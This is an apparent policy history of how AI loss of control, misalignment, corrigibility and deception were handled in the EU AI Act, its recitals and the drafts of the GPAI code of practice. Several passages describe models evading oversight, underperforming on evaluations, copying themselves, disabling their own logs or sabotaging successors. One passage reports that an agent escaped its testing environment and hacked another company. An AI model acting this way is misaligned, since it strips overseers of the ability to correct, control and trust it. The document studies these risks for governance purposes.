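In the draft, the group was too confident about present-day systems. It wrote that current AI needs skilled scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets". The coin experiment shows why that is too simple. In a requirement on human oversight, the group also asked developers to ensure that systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". Sparse feedback is a real problem in training because people cannot check everything a system does, and it may behave differently where they do not check.

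The final guidelines still have a short section on longer-term concerns, in which the group called for regular assessments of them. But the group moved the examples to a footnote, which records that some people regard AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as long-term concerns and that many others think them unrealistic. The group also cut the explanation of how a system might lose alignment and the sentence about sparse feedback, so AGI and misalignment are classed here as moved and dropped, respectively.

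*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, reports that the long-term section "disappeared completely". That is wrong, because a footnote survived, which the article itself quotes. It also reports that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no response from either.

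The disagreement was real, whether or not the threat was decisive. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of where the public comments contradicted one another. Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, adds that its members were similarly divided. The group published a summary of the comments and of how it had dealt with them, which is more than NIST did for its generative AI profile. But because the comments on this subject conflicted, they could not have settled the question.

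Supporters of the longer text were disappointed. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls that he worked on some passages with Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, towards the end of its work, and that none of them reached the final version. He quotes Metzinger's complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed.

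Cutting the section was defensible. The guidelines were for people building and using AI in 2019, and a company with a credit-scoring model could do nothing about self-improving AGI. The group had also put misalignment in the same passage as machine consciousness, and acknowledged in a footnote that there was no widely accepted theory of consciousness. Anyone who thought consciousness too speculative for official guidance had a reason to cut the whole passage, including the part about goals. MIRI's letter to NIST five years later had a similar weakness.

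### Metzinger's account of the "red lines"

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. In an op-ed for *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger wrote that their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

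Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, first asked him whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the term "red lines" too. By his account, the group dropped three of the red lines and weakened the rest.

The published texts confirm only part of this. The December draft already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the softer heading came before the public consultation. That section has entries on citizen scoring, autonomous weapons, identification without consent and covert AI systems, but none on AI beyond human control, unless one counts the passage on AGI. Comparing the draft with the final guidelines cannot show whether members removed that red line before the public saw any text or Metzinger proposed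 it later and it never got in.

His account has better support than most claims about why a text changed. In *AI at the service of society*, slides for an event at the European Parliament a few weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and listed AGI among the unsolved issues. A second member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. But Pachl and Metzinger had both lost the argument and thought industry had too many seats. By Metzinger's count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society.

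Later publications repeat the story without adding independent evidence. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) reports as fact that industry representatives removed the red lines, and cites Metzinger. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) attributes the criticism to him and notes that he still considered the guidelines the best in the world.

Smuha partly answers criticism of the group's composition. She argues that the Commission wanted practical instructions for developers, and that writing them required engineers, lawyers and companies as well as philosophers. The final text also partly counters the charge that everything had become negotiable. The group wrote that some situations may have no ethically acceptable trade-off, and that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. Metzinger's own slides mention the first point.

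Lobbying is a better-supported explanation for one of the two deletions than for the other. There is fairly good evidence that industry members pressed for the removal of the red lines. But the members whom Klöver and Fanta name as objecting to the inclusion of long-term risks were academics, and companies had no obvious need to intervene.

Several of the red lines later returned, in some form, in the AI Act.

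| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A critical concern | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| Identifying people by their faces | A critical concern | Live police use in public banned, with exceptions |
| AI systems in disguise | A critical concern | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons | A critical concern | Outside the Act's scope |
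| AI that people can no longer understand and control | No entry of its own | No ban, but a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems |

### From the guidelines to the 2021 proposal

The Commission next published a White Paper in February 2020. Two members of the group wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the White Paper had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals and that "crucial issues were flatly removed". The group meanwhile tested its assessment list with companies and other organisations, and published a revised version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. One question on the list is whether developers have provided a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. The proposed Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt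 it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The wording is so similar that the guidelines are probably the source.

The Commission published the proposal on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses and placing requirements on high-risk ones, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts the high-risk share at an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. A model with no particular intended use did not fit the scheme, and the proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, alignment or deception by AI systems.

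Two less conspicuous passages come closer to the concepts followed here. The Commission wrote in a recital on human oversight that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to their human operator. This describes the active form of loss of control. The passage is still in the law, in recital 73. Neither NIST's main framework nor ISO/IEC's definition of controllability has anything as direct. The other passage, in an annex on technical documentation, requires providers to record what a system "is designed to optimise for". As with NIST's "optimization objectives", there is no requirement to ask whether that objective captures what the designers want.

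The definition of an AI system changed in a way that leaves more room to consider misspecification. The 2021 draft referred to "human-defined objectives". Parliament preferred "explicit or implicit objectives", and the final law uses that wording. Legislators also added in recital 12 that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. This nearly describes misspecification, but it creates no duty. NIST deleted "human-defined" from its definition during the same period.

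### When general-purpose models entered

The Council made the first changes, in a compromise text of November 2021 that mentioned general-purpose AI systems. In its position of 6 December 2022, it proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to these systems and leaving the details to later Commission rules. ChatGPT had been public for less than a week by then, so its popularity cannot explain why the Council raised the subject, though it clearly affected the later negotiations.

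Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, included a separate article on "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data. Developers would have had to design them for appropriate levels of "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research for a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. Requiring developers to achieve corrigibility, and to check it with independent experts, would have covered this tendency, which ISO/IEC's definition of controllability leaves out.

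| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Absent | "General purpose AI systems" | "Foundation models" | "General-purpose AI models" |
| Corrigibility | Absent | Absent | In an article | Absent |
| Alignment with human intent | Absent | Absent | Absent | In a recital |
| Self-replication | Absent | Absent | Absent | In a recital |
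| How well an overseer must understand a system | "Fully" | No adverb | "Sufficiently" | "Properly" |
| "Deceptive" techniques | Absent | Absent | Banned | Banned |

The word "corrigibility" was dropped from the text during the trilogue. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had proposed leaving foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which for a time put the whole chapter in doubt. In their agreement of 8–9 December, the negotiators settled on two levels of duty. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and providers of models that posed systemic risk would also have to evaluate the models and reduce the risk. Parliament's list of design qualities was removed along with the article that contained it. Nobody has published a reason for dropping "corrigibility", and there may have been no separate decision about it.

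### Where recital 110 came from

Recital 110, which explains what systemic risks are, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Neither phrase is in the Council's or Parliament's position, so negotiators must have added both during or after the trilogue.

Much of recital 110 comes from the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023 as part of their "Hiroshima process". Both texts refer to "risks from models of making copies of themselves", an awkward phrase that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have invented separately. Both also describe at length a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The G7 code refers to weapons "development, design acquisition, or use", apparently dropping a comma after "design", and the same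 comma is missing from the EU law.

The G7 had itself borrowed from the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to pay attention to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and the capacity of models to "self-replicate", in roughly that order. The concern about self-replication thus went from company promises to EU law in about a year.

The words on alignment in Recital 110 come from the Bletchley Declaration, not the G7 code. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. They wrote that substantial risks may arise from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and Recital 110 repeats this phrase word for word. The negotiators had evidently combined the two texts, which were published two days apart.

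| Subject in recital 110 | Closest source | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Control and alignment with human intent | Bletchley Declaration | Identical phrase |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | G7 code | Nearly identical |
| Self-replication | G7 code | Identical phrase |
| Chain reactions | G7 code | Nearly identical |
| Major accidents and disruption of critical sectors | Neither | Apparently the negotiators' own |

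These sources also show that the alignment wording was added no earlier than November 2023, and it was in the consolidated text that leaked in January 2024. Officials kept working on the recitals for weeks after the political agreement, so they could have added the wording before or after it. It is also unknown who suggested the wording. The Commission is a reasonable guess, since it had taken part in both international processes, but the Council and Parliament could have copied from the same public documents.

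Misalignment had therefore been absent from the EU's main AI texts for over four years before it returned, from outside the EU and in a narrower form. The expert group had worried about a system losing alignment with "human values", whereas the recital refers to "human intent".

### Alignment in a recital, systemic risk in the articles

The Act's articles do not require anyone to test whether a model is aligned. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including the sources of those risks. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3 refers to large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, but does not mention control or alignment. Recital 110 shows that the legislators had both in mind.

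Recital 110 creates no duty, but it can help interpret an existing one. If a company argued that loss of control was too speculative to fall under Article 55, the Commission could cite the recital. Without it, the Commission would have to persuade a court from the general definition alone. It could probably do so for a model that had caused an accident, but less easily for one that had only copied itself in a test.

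The wording is cautious even for a recital. The legislators wrote that general-purpose models "could pose" risks of major accidents, but they wrote only that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention" to alignment, which reports the view of others without fully endorsing it. However, Article 56 also refers to "international approaches" and requires the Commission's AI Office to take them into account when it facilitates codes of practice. This gave the drafters of the EU code of practice a basis in the articles for turning the recital's list into specific duties.

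The definition also ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A less capable model that consistently worked against its operators would fall outside the definition. A model's propensity to behave this way matters only once the model is capable enough, and the Act has no separate term for that propensity. Tying risk to capability is defensible for catastrophic risks, since a weak model can do less damage, but it does little for a business whose ordinary coding agent turns off its own activity log.

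Alignment appears once in a binding part of the Act, an annex on documentation that requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The term there refers to a technique that developers apply in training, and a provider could describe it without reporting whether it worked.

### Article 14 and the retreat from "fully"

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the 2021 proposal, overseers had to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. The Council deleted "fully", while Parliament replaced it with "sufficiently" and added "relevant". The final law requires overseers to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations".

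Requiring people to "fully" understand a high-risk AI system was never realistic. Even the engineers who train a large neural network do not fully understand it, so a hospital could not reasonably expect a nurse to. Read literally, the proposal would have ruled out most modern machine learning in high-risk uses, which the Commission showed no sign of wanting. The legislators also softened the proposal's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", which the law requires only "to the best extent possible". The change in Article 14 looks like part of a general effort to make the duties achievable.

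It does have a drawback. Metzinger's red line concerned AI that people can no longer understand *and* control, and "fully" was the closest any version of the Act came to addressing the understanding part. Under the final wording, the provider will usually decide which limitations are relevant, because it writes the instructions. A tendency to behave differently during tests would certainly be relevant to an overseer, but the provider can disclose it only after finding it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to look for it.

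Other edits strengthened the article. Parliament's version required the stop button to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state", and the law includes this requirement. A driverless forklift whose stop button only cut the power, leaving a load in the air, would not comply. Since the 2021 draft, the article has also required the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, which addresses the passive form of loss of control about as well as a legal text can. Only the recital on constraints that a system cannot override addresses the active form.

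The outcome for human control is therefore mixed. The legislators kept the duty of oversight, narrowed the understanding it requires and tightened the requirement for a stop button. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover a general-purpose model until somebody builds the model into such a system.

### "Deceptive" in Article 5

Article 5 lists the banned practices. The 2021 proposal banned AI systems that used "subliminal techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Parliament added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the addition became law with small changes. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice that the person would not otherwise have made, and if that choice causes significant harm or is reasonably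 likely to.

This rule is mainly about manipulative design. The typical case would be a company whose chatbot pressures lonely users into spending money they do not have. The Act contains no general concept of deception by an AI system.

The ban in Article 5 covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company need not have intended the result. In its February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the Commission accepted that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. A chatbot that learned to flatter users against its developer's wishes could therefore fall under the ban if the harm was serious enough, even though Parliament was probably thinking of unscrupulous companies.

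The ban in Article 5 would not help with a model that misleads its evaluators. The Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, which is when such deception matters most. An engineer misled into approving a dangerous model would have made a decision she would not otherwise have made, but Article 5 covers products that people sell or use, and her employer would not yet have sold the model. Recital 110 does not mention deception of evaluators either.

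### Position papers on the Act

The Act has a large but scattered comment record. Organisations could answer the Commission's consultation on the proposal until August 2021, and many later sent papers directly to members of Parliament and national governments. In its 2021 submission, the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems, which the proposal did not address. The Council's first text, that November, did mention them. The institute's request came before this change and concerned the same gap, but governments could see the gap for themselves, and the text did little more than say that such systems were not automatically covered.

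Companies focused on who should bear the duties. OpenAI told the Commission in a 2022 paper, which *Time* magazine later obtained, that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it in high-risk ways. On this view, most duties should fall on the business that decides how to use the model. That works reasonably well for misuse and careless deployment, but badly for a fault in the training objective, which the business cannot see. After Parliament voted in June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens and Airbus signed an open letter against its rules on foundation models.

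Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies influenced the Act from the beginning, both by lobbying the Commission to let providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and through their weight in the expert group. The Social Europe opinion piece *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* accuses them of fighting behind closed doors to keep advanced systems unregulated. If that was their aim, they failed, since the law does regulate the most capable models. They had more success with how these models are regulated, because the articles leave most of the detail to codes of practice, which is some way towards what France, Germany and Italy had wanted.

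These campaigns may well have affected the scope of the duties, and "corrigibility" may have been dropped because of the dispute over foundation models. But the campaigns do not explain the wording on alignment and self-replication well. The main dispute was over whether to regulate general-purpose models at all, and the negotiators took the language of recital 110 from texts that governments had already signed. That may have made the language unusually easy to accept, because no delegation had to defend a new idea about misaligned AI, and the member states in the G7 would have struggled to object to words they had endorsed a few weeks before.

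### The amendments of 2025–2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May 2026. It mainly delays the provisions followed here. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, and the new date is December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One reason for the delay was that the standards meant to support these requirements were late.

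The legislators also added to Article 5 a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. This ban concerns what people do with AI. The amendments did not change recital 110, the definition of systemic risk, the ban on deceptive techniques or the word "properly".

Guidance could change which systems Article 14 covers without amending it. The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and CDT Europe, a civil liberties group, objects to several of the examples. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports the group's objection that some examples wrongly suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. A company could then cite an employee's approval of each decision to avoid Article 14, which would otherwise require that employee to understand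 the system. CDT Europe wants the Commission to put more emphasis on automation bias, because an employee who is formally responsible for a decision may still approve whatever the system recommends.

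## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The code of practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all such providers, but its safety and security chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". That chapter turns the Act's general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks into specific steps.

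Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part, but only as advisers. No committee voted on the wording, so the chairs had roughly as much freedom over the text as NIST's staff have over its frameworks.

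According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second draft 336. The survey form reproduced in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants to rate each measure as well as comment on it. Participants had less than four weeks to comment on the second draft, from its release on 19 December to the deadline on 15 January.

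Some respondents published their answers. For the rest, outsiders depend mainly on the boxes in which the drafters explained what they had changed since the previous version. These boxes often give a reason for a change but attribute it only to "stakeholders". NIST, by contrast, published letters on its generative AI profile but did not respond to them individually. The final code has no such boxes, so the last round of changes is the hardest to explain.

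### Four versions of the risk list

Every version has a main list of risks that signatories must assess whatever their model is like.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Loss of Control" | "Loss of human oversight" | "Loss of control" | "Loss of control" |
| Automated AI research | A separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
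| CBRN weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed, with persuasion | Only if large-scale and harmful | Only if harmful | Only if harmful |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal | On a secondary list | An example to consider |
| Risks on the main list | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described loss of control in one line, as the inability to control "powerful autonomous" models, which did little more than repeat the name. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* renamed the risk and added examples, such as a model that evades human oversight. It did not explain the new name, which was arguably weaker because a company can oversee a model closely and still be unable to stop it.

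The drafters restored the old name in March because of feedback that it "was clearer". Stated reasons for changing a single phrase are rare in these texts. The drafters also widened the description to cover self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and alignment with "human intent or values".

The final definition of loss of control is the most precise of the four. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The model no longer has to be "autonomous", and power-seeking is now a possible cause. The drafters removed a sentence from the March draft about people causing loss of control by deliberately modifying a model or trying to bypass its safeguards.

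The definition could also cover passive loss of control, for example if a company let its models run its research until no employee could follow the work. However, the causes it names are all traits or behaviours of a model, so a signatory checking them one by one might not consider the role of its own staff.

### Misalignment and deception as sources of risk

Each version also has a longer list of possible sources of systemic risk. The drafters separated capabilities from propensities, which the Act does not do. In the first draft they called both "dangerous". They dropped the word in December, explaining that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", since many are also useful.

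| Concept | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | With "intent and/or values" | With "intent and values" | With "intent or values" | Separate entries for intent and values |
| Deceptive tendency | "Tendency to deceive" | Tendency to "deceive" | Example of using capabilities harmfully | Same as March |
| Knowing that a test is under way | Implied by "situational awareness" | Not mentioned under "self-reasoning" | Named under "self-reasoning" | Same as March |
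| Resistance to goal changes | Any | Any | Only if "harmful" | Same as March |
| Power-seeking | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed, and a cause of loss of control |

In December the drafters put "deceive" in quotation marks. They gave no reason, but probably wanted to avoid implying that a model has intentions, a worry that commenters had also raised with NIST. In March they handled this better by dropping the quotation marks and defining deception as behaviour that would "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including that of a model that notices an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. People can apply this definition without deciding what a model intends.

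The final text adds a requirement that signatories test models with techniques that minimise the risk of "model deception during model evaluations". The AI Act, NIST's 2023 framework and NIST's generative AI profile have no comparable requirement. The word "deception" also appears in the entry on harmful manipulation, where it mostly concerns people who use a model to influence others, so a company has to look for deception in two places, for different reasons.

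"Situational awareness" is researchers' term for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in ordinary use. In December, the drafters replaced the term with "self-reasoning", which they described as an ability to reason about and modify the environment. This description omitted the connection with testing, which the drafters restored in March by including a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated".

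The limit to "harmful" resistance seems sensible, because a developer would want its model to resist a criminal's attempt to retrain it. But somebody has to judge which resistance is harmful, and a developer might excuse behaviour that it would otherwise have investigated.

Misspecification is not on any of the four lists of sources, although misalignment covers many of its effects. The drafters did use the word about their own rules, saying they wanted measures to be "robust against misspecification", partly by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics. A company might satisfy such a metric without reducing the risk, much as the drone collected its reward by hovering near users. One indicator suggested in the second draft was the percentage of commitments for which a company had written procedures, whether good or bad, with a target of 100%. The drafters removed the suggested indicators in March.

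### Tests for choosing the risks

In November the drafters asked participants what should make a risk "systemic". In December they published their own answer, a list of the considerations they had used to select the main risks. Some came from the Act, such as whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Others concerned the harm, such as whether it could come quickly, spread from one system to another, be hard to reverse, or begin with very few people or events.

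The remaining considerations were practical:

- **Coverage:** major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk.
- **Assessment by providers:** methods exist, or somebody could reasonably develop them, and the company that makes the model can meaningfully apply them.
- **Established practice:** developers, scientists or others have shown that "aspects of the risk can be assessed".

The drafters did not publish a score for each risk. The table below applies their tests to the two risks whose treatment caused the most argument.

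| Test | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to advanced capabilities | Mostly | Doubtful, since weaker models discriminate too |
| Fast, spreading or irreversible harm | Yes, if it happened | Can spread widely, but is often gradual |
| Coverage | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment by providers | Partly | Partly, since much depends on how others use the model |
| Established practice | For some components | Yes |

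Loss of control easily passes the coverage test. The interim international report on AI safety names it, and the G7's code of conduct mentions models that copy themselves; both documents were on the drafters' list of frameworks. Loss of control also passes the test of established practice, though mainly because that test is easy to pass. By late 2024 researchers had tested models for components of this risk, such as self-replication and interference with oversight, but nobody could reliably estimate from the results the probability that people would lose control.

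Providers are in some ways better placed than anyone else to assess loss of control, because they can examine a model's internal workings, inspect its training and run it without its usual safeguards.

Discrimination does at least as well on coverage and established practice. Researchers were measuring bias in language models long before they tested any for sabotage. Providers are less able to assess discrimination, because a model that ranks job applications may treat groups differently depending on the employer's instructions. However, the drafters had allowed for risks that a provider could assess but not mitigate.

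The practical tests therefore do not explain why discrimination later left the main list. The drafters deleted those tests in the same draft that moved discrimination, explaining that such considerations might change over time or vary between companies. The test that counted against discrimination was whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, which comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

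In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that some of the considerations and the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same for companies that do not sign the code. That move could have removed loss of control from the code without anyone objecting to its inclusion. The drafters kept the list in an appendix, which has force because the code's measures refer to it.

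### The precautionary principle

The second draft also introduced the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows authorities to act on a serious risk before the science is complete. The drafters invoked it "especially for risks where the lack or quality of scientific data" prevented a full assessment. They asked signatories to consider where research and adoption were heading as well as what existing models could do.

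The code's drafters wrote as early as November that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". NIST had taken the opposite approach a few months earlier, when it left "speculative risks" out of its generative AI profile.

The precautionary principle survives in the final text, but only in a recital. It strengthens the case for including a risk when the evidence is thin, but not when researchers have already documented the risk well, a limitation that matters for the dispute over discrimination. It also does not show which of many uncertain risks belong on a short list.

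### The objection that loss of control is speculative

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, published its comments on the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024). It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model" and wanted the code to concentrate on harms that were already more likely, such as a widespread outage caused by faulty AI-written software, or public agencies relying on a model to assign benefits.

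Hugging Face's argument was partly about cost. When there is good shared evidence about a risk, small developers can use methods that others have published. Otherwise, each company has to invent its own, which large companies can afford more easily. Hugging Face also suspected that the list of risks followed the priorities of a few large developers, because those developers had already agreed to work on these risks. It offered this as a reasonable assumption and did not claim to know the drafters' reasons.

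The December draft gives the suspicion some support, because a risk could pass the test of established practice if model providers had already worked on it. A company could therefore influence which risks were listed by choosing which ones to study. But work by scientists and others also counted, and recital 110 of the Act had already mentioned control and alignment.

Hugging Face's complaint about definitions was fair at the time, and the drafters largely addressed it. By March they had described the risk in more detail and required at least one scenario for each selected risk, including how the harm could come about. They also gave an example of an unacceptable level of risk, in which a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting hidden weaknesses into code. They included the example only to illustrate the format, but a developer could test for this kind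 of sabotage.

Hugging Face may have had more success with its comments on automated AI research, which it said was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard". The drafters already had its submission when, a week after Hugging Face published the comments, they stopped listing automated research separately and made it part of loss of human oversight. But that draft drew 354 submissions, and others may well have made the same point.

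The word "speculative" is now harder to defend than the rest of Hugging Face's argument. According to ‘AI must remain under human direction’ (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in summer 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. The agent acted outside the limits its developer had set and harmed another company, although this was not the permanent loss of control that some definitions require. Hugging Face's concern about cost still stands, because the incident did not make it cheaper for small developers to test for such behaviour.

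### The dispute over discrimination

The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination on the main list. In December the drafters described it as a risk from "model propensities" and excluded intentional misuse, which made it another risk from a model's own behaviour. In March they moved it and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list "for potential consideration". A signatory had to assess a risk on that list only if the risk was specific to advanced capabilities and the signatory could reasonably foresee that its model would pose it.

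The move had practical effects because the March draft required companies to set measurable risk tiers, including one they considered unacceptable, for the four main risks but made this optional for other risks.

Civil society groups objected within days. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes effects on fundamental rights, and that recital 110 names bias and discrimination. In a joint letter (CDT, 2025), civil society groups added that the drafters were departing from the international scientific report, which accepts that general-purpose AI poses risks to these rights. They also feared that the code would become a poor model for later standards. The letter cites an MLex news report that EU legislators had raised "great concern" about the code.

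This objection was hard for the drafters to answer because they had relied on the same recital and international report to justify including loss of control. They needed a further reason to treat those sources as sufficient for one risk and irrelevant to the other.

They gave two reasons. First, they had "sharpened" the list to cover only risks specific to advanced capabilities. Second, some serious risks were "better addressed" through the Act's rules on AI systems, data protection law and the EU's laws on digital services and markets. On this view, discrimination depends so much on how a model is used that the right party to regulate is the employer who uses it to select staff, or the company that sells the selection tool.

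This argument has some merit, since a provider of a general-purpose model cannot know every decision its customers will use it for, and data protection rules already applied. But one biased model can pass the same fault to thousands of products whose makers cannot examine its training. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards without testing each car. The comparison suggests that some faults are easier to correct in the model than in each product built on it.

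The drafters' argument about other laws has also weakened since March 2025, because legislators made a change the drafters could not have known about. They postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those for hiring tools.

The drafters partly reversed course in the final text. Signatories must now start from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and list the risks that could stem from their model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this as the first step of risk identification. The examples that signatories must draw on include non-discrimination and privacy. The drafters also added "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of misalignment with human values, and added a new capability concerning serious and persistent infringements of these rights.

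These additions fit what the civil society groups wanted, though without explanation boxes there is no proof that the groups' letters prompted them. The additions did not restore discrimination to its old position. A company that goes through the process can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it must treat loss of control as one and assess it in every case. Loss of control is also the only one of the four risks on the final main list that is mainly about a model's own behaviour. The entries on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all begin with what a model might enable.

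### The chairs' expertise

The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests. In a statement on the final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, those responsible for the safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

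Several of the chairs and vice-chairs already knew the research on loss of control well. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical mitigation, also chaired the international report on AI safety, and his vice-chair Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of its interim edition. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, worked at GovAI. That summer, NIST had turned down GovAI's request for a loss-of-control category.

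The drafters' coverage test was therefore less independent than it looks. The frameworks they named included the interim report that two of them had produced. Many governments backed that report, and the drafters also named three other frameworks, so the risk would probably have passed the test anyway.

The drafters' expertise probably explains the code's detail better than it explains the inclusion of loss of control. Any drafters would have found control and alignment in recital 110. But the recital does not mention collusion between models or power-seeking, and a newcomer reading it would not have thought to worry about models that underperform in tests. AI safety researchers discuss all three subjects. Loss of control was already in the first draft, so the 354 submissions on that draft cannot explain its inclusion, though the 427 earlier submissions could.

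The chairs sometimes chose softer language. In December they adopted "loss of human oversight" and put "deceive" in quotation marks. The drafts do not show who proposed either change, or whether the experts in the safety groups disagreed about discrimination.

### What signatories must do

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers "must always assess" the four named risks. Assessment here means more than adding a paragraph to a report. Suppose a signatory is about to release a coding agent and wants to know whether it might turn off its own activity log, as in the earlier example. The code would take the company through these steps:

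1. It describes scenarios in which people could lose control of the model, such as one in which the agent disables monitoring and then copies itself to another server.
2. It gathers outside information, including research and reports of incidents with similar models.
3. It tests the agent, looking for tendencies as well as abilities and using methods that make it harder for the model to hide either.
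4. It estimates the risk and compares the result with criteria that it set in its safety framework.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.

The company must complete this process at least before placing the model on the market and report to the AI Office on what it did. Lighter checks continue throughout development and after release. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code improves on existing company practice partly by requiring companies to consider a model's propensities and access to tools as well as its capabilities.

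Testers must have suitable access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They also ask companies to check whether a safeguard has been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", wording broad enough to include a model that switches off its own monitoring.

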